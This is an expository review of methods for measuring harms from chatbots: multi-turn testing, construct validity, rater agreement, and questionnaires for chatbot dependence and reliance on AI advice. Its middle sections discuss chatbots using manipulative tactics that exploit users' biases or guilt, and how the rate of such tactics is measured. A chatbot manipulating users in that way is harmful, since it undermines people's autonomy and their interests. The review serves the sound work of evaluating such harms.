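# Validated behavioural measures for assessing harms from conversational AI agents

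## What is being measured, and what makes a measure valid

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is an AI system that people use by conversing with it. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini answer questions and help with work, while companions such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship, romance or role play. These uses overlap. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) collected 290 accounts of psychological harm from chatbot users who had experienced mental health problems. About 70% of the accounts concerned ChatGPT, and the most common purpose of the conversation was to get advice.

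Critics say chatbots manipulate people, make them dependent and worsen mental illness. Testing those claims requires measurement. Dependence, for example, is what psychologists call a construct, something a measure is meant to capture but no one can observe directly. An evaluator infers it from questionnaire answers, a chat log or a clinician's rating. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports that inference for a particular use of the score.

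### Why a test of single answers is not enough

The usual safety test for a language model is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. The evaluator sends each prompt in a new conversation and scores the reply. This works reasonably well for harms contained entirely in the text, such as slurs.

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that standard safety testing does not work for harms that build up over many exchanges. They imagine a college student who talks to a chatbot every day for several months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, yet the chatbot gradually shapes how the student makes decisions and what the student relies on for emotional support.

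They argue that small effects compound over time and that some behaviour appears only after several turns. They also object that benchmarks assume one universal user, although people differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models adjust their replies to what they infer about the person. Their most fundamental objection is that a benchmark scores the model, whereas the harm is an effect on a person. Finding manipulative language in a reply does not show that it changed anyone's decision.

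Later work supports the point about time. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable chatbot behaviour, mainly scores replies to opening messages, but its developers also assembled 229 logged conversations in which the first violation came after a violation-free opening. Because they chose the conversations for that pattern, the set shows that late violations happen but can't be used to estimate how often. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which ran chatbots against simulated users, also found that risk emerged over the course of a conversation, so filters that check one reply at a time will mostly miss it.

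*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested the same models on isolated requests and on continuing conversations. The two rankings correlated at 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation, so single-turn results are a useful but imperfect guide to how models rank in conversation. Some models changed position considerably. GLM-4-32B ranked sixth on isolated requests but first in conversation, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. Anyone choosing between those two on single-turn scores would have picked the one that did worse in conversation.

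Ibrahim and colleagues instead propose interactive evaluation, which they do not define by whether humans take part. A study in which people rate one reply is still static, while a test with simulated users can count as interactive if it runs over many turns and somebody checks the results against real people. Once an experiment has tied a particular behaviour to a particular effect on people, evaluators can go back to cheap static tests for that behaviour. This makes the proposal less expensive than it first sounds, but it relies heavily on the original experiment, which someone would presumably have to repeat as models and users change.

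### Four levels of evidence

Ibrahim and colleagues trace a path from the properties of a model, through its behaviour, to effects on the person. It helps to split that path into four levels at which an evaluator can look for harm:

1. What the model says. A rater or a program scores individual replies, for instance for telling a lonely user that the chatbot is better company than friends.
2. How the exchange develops. The evaluator follows a whole conversation, or months of them, and looks for patterns, such as the chatbot making that remark every time the user mentions going out.
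3. What the user then believes or does. The user changes an opinion, spends money or cancels plans with friends.
4. What happens in the user's life. The user loses sleep, friendships or a job, or becomes ill.

Evidence at one level does not establish harm at the next. The lonely user may laugh the remark off, or cancel one evening and go out the following week. The clearest empirical evidence of this gap concerns the step to the third level. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people, in which how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much participants changed their beliefs or behaviour.

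Harm can also occur when no single reply looks wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a person who leans on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support and so puts off seeing a professional. Accounts of harm in people's lives, however, do not by themselves establish what caused it. Of the accounts that Chandra and colleagues gathered, 51% involved interference with daily activities, and in some cases the effects lasted a year or more. But the researchers recruited only people who already reported a bad experience, and they relied on memory. The survey is useful for deciding what to measure, since it identified 19 kinds of chatbot behaviour, 21 kinds of psychological impact and 15 kinds of personal context, but it cannot show how common such harm is or what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

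Evaluators tend to measure the first level, the chatbot's replies, because a developer can score them in an afternoon, before release. Life outcomes, the fourth level, take months to measure, and ethics rules forbid researchers to cause serious harm in order to measure it. Public concern is mostly about life outcomes, so much of the argument over chatbot harm is about how much evidence from replies can show about them.

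### Constructs that get mixed up

Vocabulary is a second source of confusion. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, read 51 peer-reviewed works on people's engagement with conversational AI and found trust, reliance, attachment, problematic use and dependence treated as points on one continuum. Yan selected and coded the works alone and does not present the review as systematic, so its counts warrant some caution, but the distinctions between these concepts do not depend on the counts.

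Trust is an expectation that a chatbot is competent or well-meaning. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output or handing it a task or a judgment. Either can occur without the other, since a student with a deadline in an hour may rely on a chatbot without trusting it, and a careful lawyer may trust one and still check every citation. Overreliance means following a chatbot when it is wrong, or when its answer should have been checked. Identifying overreliance therefore requires information about the answer as well as the person, so a question like "how often do you use AI for decisions?" cannot distinguish sensible delegation from careless delegation.

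Attachment is emotional closeness: taking comfort in the chatbot, confiding in it, missing it. Emotional dependence is a need for its company or reassurance that impairs control over use or harms the person's life. Picture two people who each talk to a companion for two hours every evening. One sleeps well, sees friends and would be sad to lose the app. The other has tried to stop three times and is failing at work. Both may be attached, but only the second shows signs of dependence, and a log of hours would not tell them apart. Problematic use covers loss of control, withdrawal-like distress and interference with daily life whatever the motive, so it also takes in someone who cannot stop asking a chatbot to do their coursework and feels nothing for it. (Yan puts dependence and problematic use in a single category. Keeping them separate preserves the difference in motive.)

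Yan proposes sorting chatbot use by what the person wants from the chatbot and how well they control their use, and presents this as an untested hypothesis. The proposal already explains why two studies of "AI dependence" may have studied different things. Some questionnaires with "dependence" in their names cover lost control, while others cover outsourced thinking or closeness.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses persuasion as the umbrella term for influence that a person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception is the special case of instilling a false belief. Manipulation does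 not always require a false belief, since a chatbot can exploit someone's guilt using only true statements, and fact-checking the transcript would not detect this.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that honest and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. Real conversations mix the two, so a rater usually has to mark individual tactics within a conversation instead of classifying the whole conversation as honest or manipulative.

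### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm, which call for different measures. Process harm is the attempt to get round a person's reasoning, which fails to respect their autonomy whether or not it works. Outcome harm occurs when the person ends up with a belief or a course of action that damages their interests. Either can occur without the other. A manipulative sales pitch that the customer ignores involves process harm but no outcome harm. Honest argument can also lead to a harmful outcome. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone is persuaded with good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, but nobody knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

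Akbulut and colleagues assess process harm by measuring propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. They assess outcome harm by measuring efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs and behaviour change compared with a control group. They call this "persuasive" efficacy because a participant may have changed their mind in response to a good argument. It is also a proxy for harm, because the experimenters could not ethically let participants be harmed.

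Whether propensity or efficacy matters more depends partly on who is using the measure. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it tests outcomes. A developer checking a model before release can reliably observe only the model's behaviour. The developer's test would also serve the law's purpose if propensity predicted efficacy well, but so far the evidence for that link is weak. Propensity scores are still usable as they stand for anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, but there is much less reason to use them if only consequences matter.

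### Validation as an argument from evidence

Validating a measure means showing that its scores support a particular claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start with the claim and ask how far it goes beyond what was measured. In their example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is strong evidence that it can do textbook linear algebra but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, reporting that a chatbot missed the suicide risk in 12 of 200 test conversations requires little inference, but claiming that it is safe for teenagers requires much more evidence.

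Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from political science that divides measurement into steps. Evaluators begin with a background concept, such as everything people might mean by being hooked on a chatbot. They narrow it to an explicit definition, such as repeated failure to cut down together with harm to work or relationships. Then they build an instrument, such as a questionnaire or instructions for raters, and apply it to get scores. Separating the steps lets users, parents and clinicians debate whether the definition is right without knowing any statistics, separately from statisticians' debates about whether the questionnaire fits the definition.

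Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the chain holds:

| Evidence | What it asks | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions or test conversations cover the construct? | A dependence questionnaire that asks only about hours of use leaves out lost control. |
| Internal structure | Do the parts group together as the definition implies? | If dependence consists of craving and disruption, answers should fall into those two clusters. |
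| Reliability | Are scores consistent across items, occasions or raters? | Two clinicians reading the same chat log should usually agree on whether the chatbot missed a suicide risk. |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with other measures of the same construct? | People who score high on one chatbot-dependence scale should score high on another. |
| Discriminant validity | Is the score distinct from measures of other constructs? | A dependence scale that ranks people just as a loneliness scale does is probably measuring loneliness. |
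| Criterion validity | Does the score match or predict an independent outcome? | High scorers should show more impairment when a clinician who has not seen the scores interviews them. |
| Measurement invariance | Does the score mean the same thing in different groups, languages or products? | "I use it every day" may reflect isolation in a companion app and ordinary homework in a general assistant. |

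Evidence in one row can't replace evidence in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover. Researchers also tend to fill the easier rows first. For the dependence and attachment scales in Yan's review, the most common evidence was on internal consistency and factor structure, both of which a researcher can compute from a single survey. There was much less evidence on invariance, prediction over time, and whether the scales separate reliance, attachment and lost control from one another.

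AI benchmarks have similar problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is typical for concepts such as "harmlessness".

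In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked convergent and discriminant evidence directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often did not, and some correlations were negative. BBQ, a widely reported bias test, asks questions such as whether a man or a woman is strong when the passage gives no way of knowing. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. On the usual accuracy score, BBQ's model rankings were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Using a language model as the judge in both benchmarks of a pair also predicted their similarity better than a shared concept did, so two tests can agree because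 they share a judge.

"Bias" may be several things that have no reason to correlate, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They also found that tests of refusal and tests of excessive refusal rank models in roughly opposite orders, as designed. They studied only single-turn tests, so their results do not show how the newer multi-turn tests of chatbot harm would perform.

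### A worked example of agreement between raters

Much of the evidence about chatbot safety rests on human ratings, and the usual first check is whether raters agree. In an invented example, two clinicians each label 100 chatbot replies safe or unsafe.

| | B says unsafe | B says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says unsafe | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A says safe | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

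They agree on 80 replies, which sounds good. But two people who label at random will also agree quite often, especially when most labels are "safe". Each clinician says "unsafe" 30% of the time, so chance alone would make both say "unsafe" on 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of replies and both say "safe" on 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%, or 58% agreement in all. Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

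κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The clinicians scored 0.52, so they share a standard, but only loosely. Of the 40 replies that at least one clinician called unsafe, they agreed that half were unsafe.

Kappa also depends on how rare the unsafe replies are. Suppose both clinicians had called 5 replies unsafe and 75 safe, with the 20 disagreements again split evenly. Raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would rise to 74.5% and kappa would drop to about 0.22. Serious failures are rare in most chatbot data, so a report that gives only percentage agreement can hide how little the raters agree beyond chance.

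Agreement between clinicians varies widely across studies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health. Their intraclass correlations, which measure agreement on numerical ratings, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The disagreement was systematic because each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy, so averaging more raters would not remove it. Clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test built around adolescents' conversations, concluded from their calibration sessions that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective. Yet chance-corrected agreement reached 0.77 in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations.

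These statistics are not directly comparable, but differences in how they are calculated are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The topic cannot explain it either, because the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide. The rubric or the raters' training may account for it. In either case, a measured level of agreement applies only to the raters and instructions used, so an evaluator who changes either has to check agreement again. High agreement also does not prove that the ratings are correct, because clinicians trained in the same school can share a blind spot.

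### Validated for what use, and in whom

A scale or test is validated for a particular use and population, but developers and researchers often call one "validated" without specifying either. A questionnaire with a fair amount of random error may work well for comparing average scores between users of two versions of a chatbot, because the errors largely cancel over thousands of people. But it could be useless for determining whether a particular person has a problem. Using it to set a legal limit would raise further questions, such as whether a company could lower the score without reducing the harm.

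Validity also depends on the population being measured. Wallach and colleagues hold that evaluators must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, results differed significantly between the United States, Britain and India, and between conversations about health, finance and public policy. The studies in Yan's review drew heavily on students, many of them in China, and rarely compared cultures directly. A dependence scale that works in one of those samples may well work for thirteen-year-olds who use companion apps or seventy-year-old men who live alone, but evaluators need evidence from those groups before using the scale to make decisions about them.

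## Measuring dependence and problematic use by questionnaire

Most research on dependence uses questionnaires. People rate how far they agree with statements such as "I get restless when I can't use the chatbot", and the researcher adds up the ratings. Questionnaires are cheap and can detect cravings and distress that don't appear in chat logs. Whether the total measures what the scale is named for depends on how the developers chose the statements and what they compared the scores with.

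### How the CAIDS was built

The Conversational AI Dependence Scale (CAIDS) is a useful example because its developers documented each step. In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) first asked 64 Chinese students to rate their own dependence on chatbots from 1 to 9. They then interviewed the 31 whose ratings were above the average of 7.88. Interviews provide evidence about a scale's content because they tie its questions to experiences people report. But the researchers interviewed only students who felt very dependent, so this step could not show what separates them from heavy users who feel fine.

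Six doctoral students in psychology then settled on 51 candidate items, drawing on the interviews and older scales for internet, smartphone and gaming problems. The items covered eight themes, including tolerance (needing more use for the same effect), relapse, virtual intimacy and letting the AI do one's thinking.

The next step was exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Chen and colleagues gave the 51 items to students, kept 547 usable questionnaires, and removed items that belonged to no group or to several. Twenty items in four groups remained:

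- Uncontrollability (5 items): frequent, growing use that the student cannot rein in.
- Withdrawal symptoms (5 items): unpleasant feelings when the chatbot is unavailable.
- Mood modification (4 items): using the chatbot to feel better.
- Negative impacts (6 items): conflict with relationships and other activities, and mental laziness.

These four groups accounted for 74% of the variation in answers to the 20 items. The step also changed the construct, because virtual intimacy was a theme in the interviews but has no dimension of its own in the finished scale. As a result, the CAIDS has limited coverage of romantic or companionable use.

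Anyone scoring the four parts should use the corrected item table. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Correction* that the original column headings were in the wrong order. A researcher who followed the original headings would have scored the negative impact items as uncontrollability.

Exploratory analysis will find some pattern in almost any data, so the developers needed a second sample. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher fixes the groups of items in advance and checks how well they reproduce the correlations in new data. For example, if two items have loadings (correlations with their own factor) of 0.8 and 0.7 and belong to the same factor, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If they belong to different factors that correlate at 0.5, the predicted correlation is 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28. Fit indices summarise how far the predicted correlations are from the observed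 ones.

In a new sample of 687 students, the four-factor model fit the data acceptably but not closely. Its CFI was 0.92 (1 is perfect and 0.90 is a common minimum), and its RMSEA was 0.07 (0 is perfect and values above 0.08 usually count as poor). This shows that the grouping of items holds up in similar students from the same five cities, but not that each group measures what it is named for.

Chen and colleagues' figures do not fully support their claim that the four dimensions are distinct. Their test requires each dimension to share more with its own items than with any other dimension. However, withdrawal and negative impacts correlate at 0.77, while the link between negative impacts and its own items is 0.75. People who report one tend to report the other, and the scale does not separate the two well.

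Students' scores also correlated with social media addiction (0.51), loneliness (0.35) and insecure attachment (0.39). In a further sample of 892 students, the total score correlated at 0.74 with difficulties in friendships and 0.43 with depression, but at only −0.05 with general wellbeing. Part of the friendship correlation comes from overlap between the questions, because the negative-impacts items cover conflict with real-life relationships and the friendship items cover the weakening of offline friendships.

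Men scored higher than women, but this shows a real difference only if the questionnaire works the same way for both sexes (measurement invariance). The developers listed a test of this in the heading of their second study but did not report it. They also did not retest the same students, so the stability of scores over a few weeks is unknown.

### Why high internal consistency proves little

Internal consistency for the CAIDS total and its parts ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, and for standardised items it depends on only two things, the number of items k and their average correlation r:

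α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha rises with the number of items, k, so a long scale gets a high alpha almost automatically. For example, a 20-item scale might have ten items about delegating homework and ten about loving a companion, with correlations of 0.6 between items in the same set and only 0.1 between items in different sets. The average correlation over all 190 pairs is about 0.34, and alpha is 0.91. Most articles would call that excellent, although the scale measures two largely unrelated things.

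### Addiction, attachment and delegation

The main scales are based on three different ideas of dependence. The CAIDS treats it as a behavioural addiction, marked mainly by loss of control and withdrawal. Two shorter scales also treat it as an addiction: the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale adapts psychiatric criteria for internet gaming disorder, and the Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence Scale (PUCAI-6) adapts six questions about social media addiction. This approach focuses on the signs that would worry a clinician, but it assumes that chatbot use becomes a problem in the same way gaming does, which nobody has established.

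A second group of scales measures attachment. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) developed the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*. They interviewed 52 emotionally engaged users, 35 of whom described the chatbot as a romantic partner, then surveyed 673 Chinese users and identified four dimensions: emotional realism (feeling that the bond is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. HAABI scores correlated more strongly with the share of conversation that was emotional (0.44) than with daily minutes of use (0.27), so time spent is a poor measure of the bond.

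Chen, Xue and colleagues deliberately took no position on whether the bond is harmful. Higher scorers reported more flourishing (correlation 0.53), although the flourishing questions covered only the effects of talking to the AI. A high HAABI score is therefore not evidence of harm. The average score rose from 2.23 among people who called the AI a tool or assistant to 4.17 among those who called it a friend, partner or family member. This is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the scale because the same people supplied both the label and the score.

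The third idea is dependence as delegation, which means handing over tasks and decisions. The Large Language Model Dependency Scale (LLM-D12) measures this with six items, such as "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making", and scores them separately from six items on companionship. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) tested a translation with 386 people in Spain. A two-factor model fitted their answers much better than a one-factor model, which supports scoring delegation and companionship separately.

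Overall fit was weaker, with an RMSEA of 0.10. When planning the sample size, Tran and colleagues had used 0.08 to represent a poorly fitting model. They argue that RMSEA can exaggerate misfit in small models and that the other indices were mostly acceptable, but the first argument is stronger for models smaller than this one.

The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (AICDS) combines questions on excessive trust, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without a chatbot. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026) tested a Spanish translation on 200 students in Paraguay and again found a single factor.

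| Scale | Construct | Items | Population studied | Evidence of validity | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIDS | Addiction-like dependence on chatbots | 20, in four parts | Chinese university students | Interviews; structure held in a second sample; correlations with other questionnaires | Retest, invariance, cut-off; clear separation of withdrawal from negative impacts |
| LLM-D12 | Instrumental and relationship dependency | 12, in two parts | English and Arabic speakers | Same two parts in both languages | A point at which reliance becomes harmful |
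| LLM-D12, Spanish | As above | 12, in two parts | Adults in Spain who used a chatbot almost daily or felt dependent | Two factors beat one; scores rise with internet addiction and trust | Good fit on all indices; invariance across languages; follow-up |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Addiction-like use of ChatGPT | 11 | ChatGPT users | Scores fairly consistent between items and on retest | Invariance; link to impairment; other chatbots |
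| PUCAI-6 | Addictive use of conversational AI | 6 | Conversational AI users | Scores rise with social anxiety, loneliness and rumination | Items on delegated thinking; separate scores for different kinds of use |
| AICDS | Trust, compulsive consultation and difficulty coping without a chatbot | 8 | General chatbot users; students in Paraguay | Single factor in both versions | Invariance; cut-off; stable links to mental health |
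| HAABI | Emotional bond with a chatbot | 20, in four parts | Chinese adults | Structure held in a second half of the sample; higher scores among people who call the AI a friend or partner | Link to impairment; other cultures; follow-up |

The scales' names are little help in choosing between them. Yan, for instance, lists two separate instruments called the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. The table describes the 11-item one, which is based on addiction criteria.

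### Equal scores, different people

A single total can hide large differences even within one scale. Here are two invented students who fill in the CAIDS, rating each item from 1 to 6:

| Part of the scale | Items | Student A's rating of each item | Student B's rating of each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollability | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Mood modification | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Withdrawal symptoms | 5 | 2 | 3 |
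| Negative impacts | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Total score | 20 | 67 | 67 |

Student A uses a chatbot constantly and enjoys it, with little sign of harm, while Student B uses it less but reports damage to friendships and study. A counsellor would want to see Student B first, but the total questionnaire score provides no basis for that priority.

A questionnaire score can also hide why someone uses a chatbot. Tran and colleagues point out that a person who uses one intensively to work faster and a person who uses one to cope with loneliness may get similar "problematic use" scores. Adding together the scores from the two halves of the LLM-D12 would cause the same problem, since 30 points for delegation and 12 for companionship give the same total as the reverse.

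### What two reviews found

Two reviews from 2026 examined whether researchers measure what they say they measure. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) searched two databases in July 2025 and narrowed 1,664 records to 37 studies. They recorded how each study defined the problem, then read and reclassified the available questionnaire items.

Studies' definitions of the problem often differed from what their questionnaire items measured. Six studies defined the problem as emotional dependence, but four of those used addiction-type items and only one used items about the emotional bond. Another study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. One scale had a factor named "functional dependence" that mostly measured trust in the chatbot's answers. Researchers had also reused scales to measure constructs other than the ones the scales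 were validated for.

Yan reaches much the same view of the evidence in a narrative synthesis of 51 records that covers ten representative instruments. Evidence of internal consistency is common, but there is little evidence of invariance, of prediction over time or of links to independently assessed impairment. Of the 22 empirical studies that Yan used for claims about correlates and effects, 16 offered weak evidence about causation, six moderate and none strong.

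Both reviews have limits. Dagnino and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work in English, did not grade the quality of the studies, and searched too early to include the CAIDS or the HAABI. Seventeen of their 37 studies came from China, and 20 sampled university students. Yan kept no complete record of the searches and warns that a gap in the table of instruments may mean only that the review missed the evidence. The two reviews also draw on overlapping literature, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the CAIDS, which only Yan's review covers, has the same gaps that Dagnino and colleagues describe.

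The lack of demonstrated links to impairment matters because correlations between questionnaires vary across studies. In Paraguay, students who screened positive for anxiety had slightly higher AICDS scores, but the difference disappeared once Barrios and colleagues adjusted for personal and academic background. They found no significant link with depression. The Chinese students' CAIDS scores correlated with both anxiety and depression. Differences in scale, country or sample size could explain the discrepancy, but these studies are not enough to determine which.

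### Why nobody can count the "addicted"

Estimating how many users are addicted requires a cut-off, a score above which a person counts as a case. Barrios and colleagues state that the AICDS has none, and the CAIDS developers do not report one. Chen and colleagues still call dependence among Chinese students "relatively high". The average in their second sample was 3.83 on the six-point scale, just above the midpoint of 3.5, which has no clinical meaning.

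Setting a cut-off requires an independent diagnosis to compare scores with. For the PHQ-2, a two-question depression screen that Barrios and colleagues also used, that diagnosis is major depression. About 83% of people with major depression score 3 or more, and about 92% of those without it score below 3. Chatbot addiction has no official diagnosis, so researchers cannot calculate the equivalent figures for a chatbot scale.

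Even a good cut-off would not make counting simple. Suppose a chatbot scale performed as well as the PHQ-2, and 30 out of 1,000 users truly had a serious problem. The scale would flag about 25 of them, along with about 78 of the other 970. A survey would report roughly 10% "addicted" when the true figure was 3%. Researchers who know a test's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

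Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test catches (0.83 here), and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears (0.92). The formula requires both values. With a flagged rate of 0.1025, it gives an estimated true prevalence of 0.03.

The samples also rule out estimating how common a problem is in the population. The CAIDS developers used convenience samples of students, and Tran and colleagues excluded people who neither used a chatbot regularly nor felt dependent on one. These choices are reasonable when testing a scale.

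### Do addiction scales turn ordinary use into illness?

Critics of the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" argue that signs such as preoccupation or growing use often involve no real impairment. For example, someone who thinks about a chatbot all day may be using it to write software. Dagnino and colleagues share much of this concern and compare productive delegation to using a calculator or a search engine. They note that several questionnaires include items about preferring to find information with AI, which a satisfied, healthy user would endorse.

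But some users report tolerance, withdrawal and compulsive use, and discarding the addiction model would mean no longer asking about them. Dagnino and colleagues would keep those questions, measure how much people use chatbots separately from how much harm follows, and reserve the word "problematic" for impairment, lost control or distress. The CAIDS results lend this some support, since negative impacts correlated with depression at 0.54, compared with 0.27 for mood modification and 0.25 for uncontrollability. The questions closest to harm were the most informative, and a total score dilutes them with less informative ones.

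Addiction items can also miss people who consider themselves dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 described themselves as dependent on chatbots. On average, those 74 disagreed with items from existing dependence scales. When asked what dependence meant, participants described habitual use, saving effort, handing over learning or decisions, and feeling their own abilities fade. Few of the self-described dependent users sought companionship.

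The scales may be wrong, or the young adults may have been using "dependent" more loosely than a psychologist would. Milton and colleagues did not assess impairment independently, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The data do show that ranking people is easier than classifying them. The items put people in roughly the expected order, with self-described dependent users giving higher agreement ratings than other users to statements such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots". But nearly everyone was on the "disagree" side, so a cut-off at the middle of the scale would have missed most of those who said they had a problem.

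### Self-reports compared with chat logs

All these scales assume that people know how they use chatbots. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested part of that assumption with 52 American adults who used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions. Participants first said which of eight roles they gave the chatbot and ranked those roles by frequency. In four of the roles the chatbot supplies the judgment, for example by choosing what the person should do, while in the other four it helps people reach their own, for example by setting out options. Participants then submitted their chat histories to a tool that used a language model to classify 140,834 messages.

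Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role. Making decisions for the user ranked third in the self-reports but first in the logs, while laying out considerations ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the logs. When one of a participant's three most common roles in the logs had the chatbot supply the judgment, the participant had ranked that role near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. Limiting the logs to the previous six months, the period participants had been asked about, did not change the pattern.

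Some of the gap could come from the classifier or from participants understanding the roles differently. The classifier, a language model, agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other (a kappa of at least 0.67), and 92% of participants accepted the report on their use as accurate. The sample is a bigger worry, because of 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished, and people willing to hand over years of chats may be unusual. Cheng and colleagues also did not observe whether anyone followed the advice or administer a dependence scale.

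Even so, the result raises doubts about the delegation items in scales such as the LLM-D12, which ask about the behaviour that participants under-reported. Because the error ran in one direction, a larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. Logs can't settle questions about distress or failed attempts to cut down, however, and often only the user can answer them.

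### Which scale for which purpose

The CAIDS is the most detailed option for comparing groups of adults on loss of control and its consequences, provided the researcher reports its four parts separately. Its structure needs rechecking before it is used outside Chinese universities. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale is a better candidate for following the same people over time because it has retest evidence, which the CAIDS lacks, but it only covers ChatGPT.

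The LLM-D12 is the best choice for measuring whether people depend on a chatbot for tasks or for company, and its two halves should be scored separately. A study of companion apps could use the HAABI to measure the user's bond with the chatbot, and separate measures of sleep, work and friendships to find out whether that bond is harmful. In a long survey with room for only a few questions on dependence, PUCAI-6 or the AICDS will rank respondents roughly. Total scores on the two scales are not interchangeable, and neither scale measures illness.

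Researchers who want to know how often people delegate decisions should use logs if they can get them, and treat questionnaire answers as a record of what people believe about themselves. None of these scales is ready for diagnosing an individual, estimating how many users are addicted or setting a legal limit. The samples also leave out younger teenagers. The minimum age was 17 for the CAIDS and 18 for the HAABI, the Spanish LLM-D12 and the Paraguayan AICDS.

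## Measuring reliance by what people do with a chatbot's advice

Researchers can use chat logs to see how often people ask a chatbot to decide for them, but rarely whether they then do what it suggests. To observe that, they use an experiment borrowed from the study of advice between people. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The first answer lets researchers tell whether the participant changed their mind or already agreed with the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice, and 20 of them used this two-step design.

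### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance to it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a job will take 40 hours, sees a chatbot's estimate of 80, and settles on 60. The weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it outright.

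People usually give advice less weight than their own opinion. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. A chatbot with a weight of advice of 0.4, meaning that people move 40% of the way towards its advice, is therefore about as influential as an ordinary adviser.

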